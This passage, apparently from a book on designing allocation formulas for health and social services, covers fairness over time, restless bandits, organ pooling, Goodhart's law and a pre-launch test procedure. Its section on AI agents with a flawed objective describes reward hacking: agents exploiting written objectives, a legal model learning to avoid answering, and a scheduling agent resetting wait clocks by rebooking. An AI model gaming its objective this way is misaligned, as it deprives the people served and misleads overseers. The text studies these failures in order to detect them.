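Weights taken from the public may reflect its prejudices. Someone who gives a heavy drinker lower priority may be judging the person's medical prospects or their character, and a forced choice can't separate the two. The usual reply is to decide which features may count before asking people how much each should count. The lung committee did this, guided by federal law, so nobody could give weight to a patient's race or income. A permitted feature can still put some people at a disadvantage, as the number of dependants does for people without children. Before adopting the elicited weights, the agency can simulate allocations that use them and check which groups lose.

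Answers also depend on how the question is worded, as they do in surveys of inequality aversion. The lung survey asked about surviving at least one year after a transplant, but the final score uses five-year survival. One participant wrote, "My vote would be different for longer-term outcomes." An agency should ask about the measure it will use and let people revise their answers after seeing what the weights would do. It should also word the question in more than one way, because a weight that changes with the wording isn't precise enough to decide close cases.

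Averaging can produce a compromise that few people hold. If half of a group wants 90% on urgency and half wants 10%, the average is 50%, which nobody wants. Patients and hospital staff in the lung survey gave extreme answers in both directions when weighing urgency against survival after transplant, but the average leaned only mildly one way. Alcorn partly dealt with this by publishing each group's results and calculating a version that counted every group equally, so that the many hospital staff didn't dominate. Voting by separate models, as in Pittsburgh, is another option, but somebody still has to decide how many votes each group gets. Lee's participants gave the charity's staff the largest share and the donors the smallest.

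None of these methods binds the people who can later change the formula. The lung weights came out of a survey, simulations and public consultation, but a board then voted to change them before the public could comment on the change. An agency can reduce that risk by fixing in advance who may change a weight and what modelling must be published first. Consultation is possible even in an emergency. According to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023), the correction to the blood type points that year had a two-week public comment period, and the new points took effect about a month after comments opened.

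## Allocating the same resource repeatedly

Most services allocate the same resource repeatedly. Repetition can turn a small unfairness into a large one if the same people lose every time, or remove it if people take turns. Each round can also change what people need in the next one and the records kept about them.

Suppose a clinic bus can visit one village a week. A visit to Ashby adds 4 units of health and a visit to Thorpe adds 3. A system that maximizes total health sends the bus to Ashby every week and never to Thorpe. Applying maximin to each week separately gives the same result if total health breaks ties. One village gets nothing whichever way the bus goes, so the two options tie at zero. If the system instead adds up each village's benefits over seven weeks before applying maximin, Ashby gets three visits and Thorpe four. Each village then gains 12 units, and the total falls from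 28 to 24.

### Taking turns

Lodi, Olivier and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare*, worked out when taking turns helps. They average each party's benefit over a number of rounds and measure unfairness on the averages. If the resource comes in whole units, the smallest number of rounds that can give everyone the same benefit, other than nothing, is

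T = (L/t1 + L/t2 + … + L/tn) / a, rounded up

Here a is the number of units available per round, t1 to tn are the whole-number benefits that each party gets from one unit, and L is the least common multiple of t1 to tn. For the two villages, L is 12, so T is 12/4 + 12/3 = 7 weeks.

Taking turns has no advantage if the planner can divide the resource as finely as they like and benefits rise in proportion to the amount received, because the planner could achieve the same average result in a single round. Two clinics can share ten divisible nurse-days as fairly in one week as over a year, but they can share a single bus more fairly over a year because it can't be split.

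Reaching exact equality can take too long to be useful. In one of Lodi and colleagues' examples, it takes 1,109 rounds, but 15 rounds bring the two parties within 0.1% of each other.

Correcting the imbalance one round at a time can also fail. Suppose districts A, B and C share one ambulance. Each day it is stationed in B or C, that district gains 1 unit of benefit and A gains half a unit. A's own base is badly sited, so a day there gives A only 0.1 units and the others nothing. A planner who each day minimizes the gap in total benefit so far between the best- and worst-served districts will always station the ambulance in A, because any other choice opens a wider gap. After ten days A has 1 unit and the others have none. Alternating between B and C would have given all three districts 5 units each.

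Lodi and colleagues tested their method on the Dutch city of Utrecht, which had 19 ambulances, 18 bases and 217 zones. A zone counted as covered if enough ambulances, from one to four depending on population density, could reach it within 15 minutes. Each day's plan had to cover at least 95% of the zones. No placement covered every zone, so using the same one every day would have left the same people without cover all month.

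When up to 40% of the ambulances could change base overnight, the best plan covered every zone on at least 22 days out of 30. When only 30% could move, the best plan the program found in 20 minutes covered the worst-served zone on 15 days. Lowering the share of zones that had to be covered each day from 95% to 85% raised the worst-served zone's coverage from 22 days to 25, but average coverage fell from about 95% to 90%.

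### Rationing before later demand is known

The Utrecht planner knows in advance what each zone needs. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to ration medical equipment among states without knowing which would need it later. Distributing it first come, first served would have used all the stock but could have left nothing for states where the disease peaked late.

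Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz propose a rule for such cases, projected proportional allocation, in *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021). It divides the remaining stock between the current request and the expected total of later requests, in proportion to their size. Suppose an agency has 90 ventilators. One state asks for 90 now, and a second will need either 90 or none next month, with equal probability. The expected later demand is 45, so the first state gets 90 × 90/(90 + 45) = 60 and the agency keeps 30.

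The rule applies maximin to the fill rate, the share of a request that the agency meets. Manshadi and colleagues proved that no rule has a better guarantee across all possible patterns of demand. The main alternative is to promise everyone a fixed percentage, as FEMA's first formula did. This can give a stronger guarantee when total demand is fairly predictable, but it doesn't use early requests to predict later ones.

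The ventilator example also shows a weakness in the objective. If the first state gets all 90, the lowest fill rate is 100% when the second state needs nothing and 0% when it needs 90, which averages 50%. If the first state gets 45, the lowest fill rate is 50% either way. The two choices are therefore equally good by the average lowest fill rate, although giving all 90 to the first state leaves the second with nothing whenever it needs ventilators.

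Gao, Iravani and Sinclair (2026), in *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations*, simulated a truck delivering food to several sites, where the driver learns each site's demand only on arrival. Across various demand patterns and truck capacities, a better score on a maximin objective of this kind did not necessarily mean a smaller gap between the best- and worst-served sites. Optimising the order of visits together with the amounts delivered barely improved the objective but narrowed the gaps substantially. Visiting the sites with the least predictable demand first generally helped, because the driver then knew more when dividing what was left.

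Gao and colleagues recommend one maximin objective for one-off disaster relief, where the gap on a single trip matters, and another for weekly food-bank rounds, where each site's average over many trips matters more. Whichever objective a service optimises, it should also measure the gap directly.

### Restless bandits

In many health programmes, unlike in these examples, serving someone this week changes how much they would gain next week. The Indian non-profit ARMMAN runs one called mMitra, which sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of these women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can telephone some of the women each week to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far more women than calls.

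*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how ARMMAN and its research partners chose whom to call by treating the choice as a restless multi-armed bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler chooses which arms to pull, and the machines are called restless because they change even when nobody plays them.

A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. A model uses facts such as her age, income and education to predict her chance of being engaged next week, given whether she is engaged this week and whether she gets a call. Each engaged week scores 1 point, and the aim is to get the highest total over time with a fixed number of calls per week.

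Finding the exact best plan is impractical for thousands of people. The standard shortcut, which Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, gives each person an index. If the planner earned a subsidy for each week in which nobody called a particular woman, her Whittle index would be the subsidy that made calling her and not calling her equally good. Each week, the system calculates everyone's index and calls the women with the highest ones.

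These three invented women have all stopped listening.

| | Chance of listening next week without a call | Chance with a call | Chance of continuing once she listens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Bina | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Chitra | 5% | 5% | 50% |

If later weeks count as much as this one, and a call makes no difference to a woman who is already listening, the index is

index = (c − r) / (1 − (s − r))

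where c is the chance with a call, r the chance without one, and s the chance of continuing. For Asha this is 0.4/0.2 = 2, and for Bina it is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Bina responds better to the call but soon stops listening again, while one call to Asha brings two extra weeks of listening on average.

Chitra's index is zero, so she will never get a call while anyone else could benefit. The estimate may be right, for instance if she shares a phone and rarely has it. But if the estimate is wrong, the system will collect no evidence of the error, because it learns the effect of calls only from the women it calls.

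### Results in India

The first field trial began in April 2021, with 23,003 women in three groups. In one group, health workers used the Whittle index to choose whom to call. In another, they called women in order of enrolment. The third group got no calls from ARMMAN. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that the workers made about 225 calls a week in each of the first two groups and after seven weeks had reached 20% of each group. The workers did not know which group a woman was in.

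The trial measured how far engagement was below its starting level each week and added up these drops. Compared with no calls, calling by index reduced the total drop by 32%. Calling in order of enrolment reduced it by 5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that calling by index worked better than calling in order of enrolment was weaker (p = 0.098).

A second trial compared two ways of training the prediction model, using three groups of 3,000 women. Two groups each got 300 calls a week for six weeks, and the third got none. One model was trained to predict engagement accurately, as in the first trial. The other used decision-focused learning, which, like Wang and Chen's method, trains the model to improve the final choices. Calls based on the first model prevented 181 lost weeks of engagement, or 10% of the loss in the group without calls. Calls based on the second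 prevented 560, or 31%, which is about one week of listening for every three calls. The older method's drop from 32% in the first trial to 10% in the second suggests that its benefit varies a good deal.

Listening is still only a proxy for health. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) noted that nobody had yet shown a link between the scheduled calls and what mothers did. A later study of 34,453 women looked for that link. Interviewers tried to reach 3,024 women, who were either women the system had chosen to call or similar women in a control group whom it would have chosen. Of these, 1,554 completed the interview.

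The results are encouraging but modest. About 31% of the women who had been called were still taking calcium tablets after giving birth, compared with 24% of the others. For iron, the figures were 28% and 23%. Of the women who had been called, 84% knew their baby's birth weight, compared with 77% of the others. Verma and colleagues describe all three differences as significant, but the difference for iron does not meet the usual threshold (p = 0.098). The interviews also covered other health topics, and testing many questions makes it more likely that some differences arise by chance.

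ARMMAN used the system from April 2022, and it had benefited more than 350,000 mothers when the project ended in 2025. Verma and colleagues give no results by income or education, so their account doesn't show which women the calls tended to miss. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) explains that the researchers chose education and income as markers of disadvantage for fairness tests, and that ARMMAN does not record caste or religion. A gap between castes could therefore go unnoticed.

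*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) proposes two objectives that give more weight to fairness between groups. One is a form of maximin, and the other applies proportional fairness to groups. In three simulated settings, the methods using these objectives were up to several times more equitable than existing ones, without drastically reducing the total benefit. Chitra would still be a problem for maximin, because calls that change nothing can't raise the benefit of the worst off. She may need a different kind of help, such as a visit or a phone of her own.

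### Turning an official's request into a reward

An official may want poorer mothers to have priority this month. In a restless bandit, that means changing the reward, the points scored for each engaged week. Suppose Bina is poor and Asha isn't. Doubling the reward for poor mothers doubles Bina's index to 1.1, but Asha still gets the call. Bina comes first only if the reward for poor mothers is more than 3.6 times its original size. Few officials could guess that figure, and it would be different for another pair of women.

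*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write the reward. An official types a request in ordinary words, and the language model writes several candidate reward functions as code. A simulation then shows how much of the total engagement would come from each age, income and education group under each candidate. The language model reads these results, picks the candidate that best fits the request, and uses it as the starting point for the next batch. In simulations, this worked nearly as well as having people tune the reward.

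A reward that satisfies a request can still harm another group. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) asked a version of this system to "Prioritize agents with low income". The chosen reward raised engagement among low-income women but lowered it among highly educated women, whom the request had not mentioned. An official might accept that trade-off, but would miss it by checking only the figures for low-income women. When a request named two groups, the system sometimes chose a reward that harmed one of them, even though other candidate rewards were better for both.

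*Balancing Act* uses a language model to write candidate reward functions but not to make the final choice among them. The method scores each candidate on every part of the user's request, then combines the scores with a welfare function that the user chooses, such as the sum or maximin. If the user also asks for little change in groups that the request doesn't mention, the method scores the candidates on that too.

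The table shows the results of simulations based on ARMMAN's data. The middle column is the sum of the percentage changes for the groups named in the request. The last column shows how far engagement shifted within other features, so lower numbers are better.

| Who chose the reward, and what they considered | Change for the named groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, request only | +6.8% | 0.302 |
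| Language model, also told to avoid other shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Welfare function, request only | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Welfare function, with other shifts scored | +15.4% | 0.099 |

Telling the language model to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the gain for the named groups. Scoring the side effects separately cut them by about two-thirds. The method also tolerates moderate errors in the scores. If every score is within a factor α of the truth, where α is at most 1, the chosen reward loses at most a fraction 1 − α² of the best candidate's welfare, or 19% when α = 0.9.

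The simulations used real data on the women and their behavior without calls, but the effects of calls were mostly made up because ARMMAN had called too few women to estimate them well. The simulations test how well the method chooses between rewards, but can't show how real mothers would respond. Researchers have continued to work on the task. For example, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses requests such as priority for young and low-income beneficiaries to test a way of training language models.

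### A guarantee for regions that share organs

One organisation controls all the calls in the ARMMAN programme, whereas organ sharing depends on regions that may resist if they expect to lose from it. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models what happens when regions merge their separate waiting lists.

With separate lists, a region wastes an organ if nobody compatible is waiting there when it arrives, even if a suitable patient is waiting elsewhere. Merging the lists saves those organs without making anyone worse off. But it also moves organs from regions with many donors to regions with many patients, which helps the second group and hurts the first. Okada proved that some way of running a shared list always leaves every region better off. The policy with the highest total benefit often doesn't, which is the reason for adding a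 participation constraint, a condition that each region does at least as well as it would alone.

In one example, region 1 has five times as many donor organs as region 2 and a third as many patients. A transplant is worth 2 units to some patients and 1 unit to others. Maximising the total benefit sends so many of region 1's organs to region 2 that region 1 ends up well below its starting point. The table shows the average benefit per patient under separate lists and under two kinds of guarantee.

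| Patients | Separate lists | Shared list, guarantee for each region | Shared list, guarantee for each patient group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1, transplant worth 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Region 1, transplant worth 1 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Region 2, transplant worth 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Region 2, transplant worth 1 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

To meet the regional guarantee, the system can hold a lottery when patients register. The lottery moves about 46% of region 1's lower-benefit patients ahead of region 2's higher-benefit patients. Region 1's average benefit then does not change, but its lower-benefit patients still lose more than a third of their benefit. Guaranteeing each group its previous level of benefit prevents that loss but reduces the total benefit by 4.4%.

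Okada also ran the model with 2023 figures for kidney patients and donors in the 11 US transplant regions. A single list that gave every patient the same chance produced 2.58% more transplants than separate lists, but four regions were worse off. In the worst case, a patient's chance of a transplant fell by 34 percentage points. Adding a regional guarantee left no region worse off and kept the full 2.58% gain. The guarantee didn't reduce the total because this version of the model has only one type of patient, so the number of transplants doesn't depend on who gets each kidney. The model also assumes that every kidney has the same 20% chance of suiting any patient. Okada offers the result as an illustration, not an evaluation of the US system.

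A guarantee like this preserves any advantage a region started with. Patients in a region with few donors may still have a lower chance of a transplant than equally ill patients elsewhere, a difference that the single list would have removed. The guarantee is easier to defend as a way to get regions to join than as a way to treat patients fairly.

The constraint also applies only to long-run averages. A region that gives up an organ receives others in return later, at random times, so it can be behind for some time even when the policy satisfies the constraint. An agreement to share organs should therefore state the period over which regions are compared and what a region is owed if it is still behind at the end.

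## Testing the objective and detecting gaming

Even a careful designer leaves something out of the objective, because some things that matter are hard to measure and nobody thinks of others until they go wrong. The omission may do little harm if the system changes allocations only slightly. But the harder the system optimizes its score, the more it will sacrifice whatever the score leaves out. People whose jobs depend on the score may also neglect those things to raise it.

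### What happens to an omitted attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- the person always prefers more of any attribute, and the written objective rises with each attribute it mentions
- every attribute draws on the same limited resources
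- each attribute has a lowest possible level
- the machine keeps raising the written objective towards its highest feasible value.

They proved that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its lowest level. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the objective includes. This would raise the written score, so the machine could not have settled there.

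The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, x and y. Neither can fall below zero, their true value is x + y, and the resources allow any combination for which

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Neth calls the attributes happiness and beauty, but they could also be speed and thoroughness in an emergency department. Each extra unit of either takes twice as many resources as the one before. Suppose the department has 20 units of resources and uses 16 of them to provide 3 units each of speed and thoroughness. Its managers then start to reward speed alone.

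| Stage | Speed | Thoroughness | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Thoroughness starts to fall | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Further cuts | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Highest possible speed | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The early gain is real, and a manager who checked only at the second stage would conclude that the objective worked. After that, each unit of thoroughness lost brings a smaller increase in speed. In the end, thoroughness falls by two units while speed rises by only a quarter of a unit.

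An incomplete objective doesn't always leave people worse off. A department with 2 units of each would start with a true value of 4, so ending at 4.25 would be a slight improvement. The damage is limited because thoroughness can't fall below zero. If it could fall to −5, the final value would be about −0.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their second theorem that the final value can be arbitrarily low if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem holds when pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

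Neth objects that this condition implausibly rules out any limit on how bad things can get. He proposes a different condition, which a designer can apply by asking, for each omitted attribute, whether every allocation that reduced it to its minimum would be worse than the present one. If this is true of even one attribute, fully optimising the formula will eventually do more harm than keeping the present allocation.

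Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes at their present level while the machine improves the others. In the example, this stops the process at the second stage, with a true value of 6.58. The other is to let the machine work for a short period, look at the result, and give it a new objective that mentions the attributes that add the most value for the resources they use. At the third stage, a little extra resource adds four times as much thoroughness as speed, so the managers should start rewarding thoroughness. This second remedy works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Combining the remedies leads to the best feasible state, which here has 3.32 units of each attribute and a value of 6.64.

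Neth points out that both remedies need information the designer probably lacks. Nobody can be sure of holding an attribute steady without measuring it, and a designer who could measure everything would have little reason to use an incomplete objective. He suggests the less ambitious rule of stopping when things start getting worse overall, then writing a better objective. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but harm can take years to appear, and things can get worse for reasons unrelated to the system.

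### Effort, records and selection

The machine in this model changes the world only by reallocating resources. People who work under a target can also alter the records or choose whom they serve, which is partly why Goodhart's law holds. For example, a council might pay a home-care agency according to the share of its clients whose mobility score improves within three months.

The agency's staff may spend more of each visit on walking exercises and stop noticing that a client is lonely or eating badly. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their argument to AI systems and concludes that some distortion is inevitable whenever the true goal has more dimensions than the evaluation. The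 distortion can still be small, so a designer has to find out how large it is.

Staff may instead alter the record. An assessor who gives new clients a low starting score makes the same recovery look larger. Or the agency may select its clients, taking people recovering from a broken hip and turning away people with Parkinson's disease.

These responses leave different traces. When staff shift their effort toward mobility, mobility improves but something else gets worse. When staff alter the record, an independent assessor can't find the improvement. When the agency selects its clients, each person's improvement is genuine, but the clients no longer resemble the people who asked for help. The council could address the first problem by measuring more outcomes, the second by sending its own assessors, and the third by counting everybody referred to the agency, but each remedy would do little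 about the other two problems.

### England's four-hour target

Since 2004, hospitals in England have had a target for how quickly patients leave the emergency department. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, 98% of patients, later 95%, had to go home, be admitted to a ward or transfer to another hospital within four hours of arrival. Managers whose hospitals missed the target could lose their jobs.

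Departures cluster just before the four-hour mark. Economists call this bunching and can estimate a policy's effect from it by comparing the actual pattern of departures with the smooth one they would expect if four hours had no special importance. The cluster doesn't show whether staff treated patients faster, moved them to a ward to stop the clock, or recorded an earlier time.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used this method and found that the policy shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also gave more treatment and admitted more people. Mortality fell by 14%, which altering the recorded times could not have caused. The extra admissions might have saved those lives, but the researchers report in a VoxEU article that mortality fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, not in those whose admissions rose most. They caution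 that this comparison is not causal.

The target can also do harm, because a wait of four hours and five minutes counts the same as one of 24 hours. Suppose a patient with a sprained wrist has waited three hours and fifty minutes, and one with pneumonia has waited nine hours. The hospital can improve its percentage only by treating the wrist first. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine says the target steers hospitals towards the least sick in this way, according to Hackney Citizen's *A target that rewards the least sick*. In 2025–26 Homerton Hospital in London dealt with 81.7% of emergency patients within four hours, above the national standard of 78% for that year, yet 972 people waited more than 12 hours for a bed.

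The hospital's board papers attribute those waits mainly to a lack of free beds. One bed in six held a patient who was well enough to leave but had no care arranged outside. National figures support this explanation. If hospitals had been protecting the four-hour percentage at the expense of the sickest patients, that percentage should have stayed steady while the longest waits grew, but both got worse. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), the share of patients dealt with within four hours fell from 95.7% in 2013–14, the last year the health service met the standard, to 70.8% in 2022–23. The share who waited 12 hours or more rose from about 3% before the pandemic to about 10% in 2025–26. The target may have made the sickest patients wait longer in some hospitals, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the long waits.

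The national percentage also combines different kinds of department. Those that treat the most serious cases met the four-hour limit for 60.9% of patients in 2025–26, while minor-injury centres and single-specialty units met it for about 96%. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 serious cases and deals with 60% of them within four hours. If it opens a minor-injury centre that sees 500 more people and meets the limit for 96% of them, its overall figure rises to 72%, although nobody in the main department waits any less. The centre may be a good idea, but the higher percentage isn't evidence that the sickest patients are doing better.

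The official standard is still 95%, but the figure for 2025–26 was 74.9%. Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* (2026) cites a planning objective of 82%, and the Audit Office reports an aim of 85% by 2028–29. In October 2026, more than 170,000 people waited over 12 hours, according to the Royal College's response to the monthly figures (Church, 2026, *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon*).

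Much of what happens to patients after they leave the department is still not measured. The National Audit Office concludes that national data don't show well enough whether admitted patients get the right treatment at the right time. Since 2023 hospitals have had to report why a discharge was delayed only for patients who have stayed at least seven days. A new measure can also create new gaps. The government counts a patient as receiving "corridor care" after 45 minutes. Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026), a summary of testimony to MPs, records a warning that hospitals could keep the count down by leaving people in ambulances.

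### Organ procurement in the United States

Organ procurement organisations are non-profits that arrange the recovery of organs from donors, each with a monopoly in its own area. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026) explains that a rule the government finalised in 2020 requires these organisations to prove their performance with outcome data to keep their contracts. The rule scores them on how many potential donors become donors and how many organs are transplanted, but not on who receives the organs.

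ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) explains that the organisation is meant to offer each organ to patients' hospitals in the order of a national priority list, and that each hospital must decide quickly whether to accept. Out-of-sequence offers, which skip some people on the list, have become much more common since 2020.

The scoring gives the organisation a motive to skip the list. Suppose a kidney from an elderly donor has a 70% chance of reaching a patient if the organisation works down the list, because it deteriorates while hospitals turn it down. Offering it directly to a hospital known to take such kidneys raises the chance to 90%. For every 100 kidneys like this, skipping the list produces 20 more transplants and a better score. It also denies a kidney to anyone higher on the list who would have accepted it.

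The timing fits this explanation, but scoring was not the only change. In 2021 kidney allocation switched to a wider area around the donor's hospital, which put more hospitals on each list, so organisations had to wait for more refusals. Hospitals also differ greatly in which organs they accept. ABC News reports that one large study found a 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients get a kidney. An organisation could therefore skip the list to keep kidneys from going to waste, even if nobody scored its performance.

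Investigators could separate these motives by looking at which kidneys organisations allocate out of sequence. If organisations skip the list only to prevent waste, most of the skipping should involve hard-to-place kidneys, and fewer of those kidneys should go unused. If they also skip it for kidneys that the first hospital would have accepted, convenience is a more likely reason.

In 2025 the US health department directed the transplant network to deal with out-of-sequence offers and moved to decertify a procurement organisation in Miami over safety failings. On October 20, 2026, the department released a National Kidney Care Plan. The Federation's article argues for enforcing the outcome measures immediately, and notes that hospitals must still work with their assigned organisation even if the government has deemed it unsafe. Enforcement seems right, because thousands of donated organs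 go unused each year. But the regulator should also publish each organisation's share of out-of-sequence offers, broken down by how hard the organs were to place. Otherwise it will reward organisations for transplants without scoring whether they follow the priority list, which contains all the fairness rules.

### AI agents with a flawed objective

An AI agent can exploit a gap in its objective even if it has no stake in the result. In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on written objectives that differed from the true ones. They used several simulated settings, including one in which the agent set social-distancing rules during a pandemic. More capable agents often scored higher than less capable ones on the written objective but lower on the true one.

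*The Policy Cliff* (2025) formally describes one way this happens. Suppose two actions tie for the highest score on the written objective, but one is better on something the objective leaves out. An agent that settles on the other action maximizes the objective and still falls short of what its designers wanted. Ties are common in allocation, so this case is not rare.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that trained a model to answer legal questions. The score rewarded surface features of the text and did not penalize failing to commit to an answer, so the model learned not to commit. The share of its responses in the required answer format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounted for the entire drop in accuracy. When the model did answer, it was right slightly more often than before, but it answered too rarely for that to mean much. The training had apparently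 taught it to avoid the task without destroying its ability to do it.

A model that assesses applications for home care could fail in the same way. If its score depended on how thorough its reports sounded, it might refer every applicant for further assessment. No applicant would get care, but an audit of refusals would miss the problem because the model would never refuse anyone.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scores from settings with loopholes. A hypothetical agent that schedules nurses' visits could exploit either. If it is scored on the number of visits completed, it may fill the day with short ones, and the designer has to change the score. If it is scored on waiting time, it may discover that cancelling and rebooking a visit resets the clock. In that case the score is reasonable, and the designer has to fix the booking software. The paper acknowledges that the boundary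 is fuzzy, since the score and the setting define the task together.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) deliberately builds a gap between the written and the true objective into a simulated cleaning task, in order to measure how much a constraint helps. Most researchers find such gaps by accident, after training. An agency could also plant a known fault in a simulation of its own service and check whether its tests detect it.

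### A test procedure

Each step in the table catches some failures and misses others. The first four come before launch.

| Step | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay past cases | Large or unexpected changes in who gets what | Changes in people's behaviour, and options that were rare in the past |
| Vary one attribute of an invented person | Scores that move the wrong way or too far | A badly chosen target, and odd combinations of attributes |
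| Compare rankings with expert judgement | Considerations that the formula leaves out | Biases that the experts share with the data |
| Run silently on live cases | Faulty data, and people unlike those in the old records | Shifted effort, altered records and selection |
| Track omitted outcomes by group | Shifted effort, and selection if the figures include everybody referred | Altered records, and anything nobody measures |
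| Fix suspension triggers in advance | Managers explaining away bad results | Harm too small or too slow to reach the trigger |

To replay past cases, the designer runs the formula on last year's applicants and lists the people whose allocation changes most. The list is necessary because the average change can be small even when a few people lose nearly everything. Replays that rely on a simulator also repeat its mistakes, as the US lung network found when it had to correct its points for blood type.

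A formula can score old cases sensibly and still lead to bad choices when an optimiser can pick any option. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), an AI model can give three answers. Two of them make up 98% of its usual output. Their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6, and the score ranks them correctly, at 0.62 and 0.48. The third answer makes up the other 2% and has a true quality of 0.4, but it scores 0.64. A system that maximises the score always picks the third answer, yet someone who checks 20 of the model's usual outputs has a 67% chance of never seeing it. The designer should therefore also let the optimiser run freely and have people inspect the allocations with the highest scores.

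Varying one attribute means scoring the same invented person twice with a single difference, such as a diagnosis or an age. This would have exposed the UK liver score's treatment of cancer patients before anyone was denied a liver. But the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied would have passed a test that varied only race, because race was not an input and the bias came from the target the algorithm was trained to predict. The test also covers few combinations of attributes. Twenty yes-or-no attributes can be combined in more than a million ways, so the designer should also score random combinations and examine the highest and lowest results.

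For the comparison with experts, clinicians rank pairs of cases without seeing the formula's scores. The designer also needs to know how often the experts agree with one another. If two nurses agree on 80% of pairs, a formula that agrees with each of them on 78% is doing about as well as it can. The disagreements are worth reviewing one by one with the people who handle cases every day, because a scheduling clerk may know why a patient isn't ready when the surgeon doesn't.

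In a silent run, the system scores real cases as they arrive while staff decide as before. Nobody has a reason to game the scores because nothing depends on them, so the run gives a baseline for detecting gaming later. Suppose a care programme accepts people who score 60 or more. During the silent run, 50 people a month score 58 or 59, and 48 score 60 or 61. After launch, 20 score just below the threshold and 80 score at or just above it, so about 30 people a month seem to have moved across it. An independent assessor can then reassess a random sample of the people who scored 60 or 61. If the assessor confirms their scores, staff have probably become better at noticing need, but if not, staff are exaggerating need in the records.

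Once the system is live, the service should track outcomes that the formula leaves out, such as falls, complaints, very long waits and patients' accounts of their care. In *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*, the National Audit Office recommends adding patient experience to routine monitoring of hospitals. The figures should cover everyone referred to the service as well as those it accepted, and should show each group separately. Launching in some districts before others helps with the problem Neth raised, because a bad winter or a closed care home usually affects both sets of districts, while harm from the system appears only where it is running.

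The service should decide before launch which results would make it suspend the system, because managers who have spent years on a project can always find another explanation for bad figures. The triggers have to allow for chance. Suppose a service checks ten groups every month, and each group would set off the trigger by chance alone one month in 40. If the results are independent, the service has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in any month and a 95% chance over a year. If it requires the same group to set off the trigger two months running, the yearly chance falls to about 7%, but real harm continues for at least another month. The first month could start an investigation, and the second could lead to suspension. A single death or serious injury that the system plainly caused should be enough to suspend it.

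Someone outside the project should have the authority to suspend the system, and the service needs another way to make decisions as soon as that happens. After a judge barred Arkansas's home-care algorithm, thousands of cases piled up. A service that keeps its old procedure ready, with staff who still know how to use it, can set lower thresholds for suspension.
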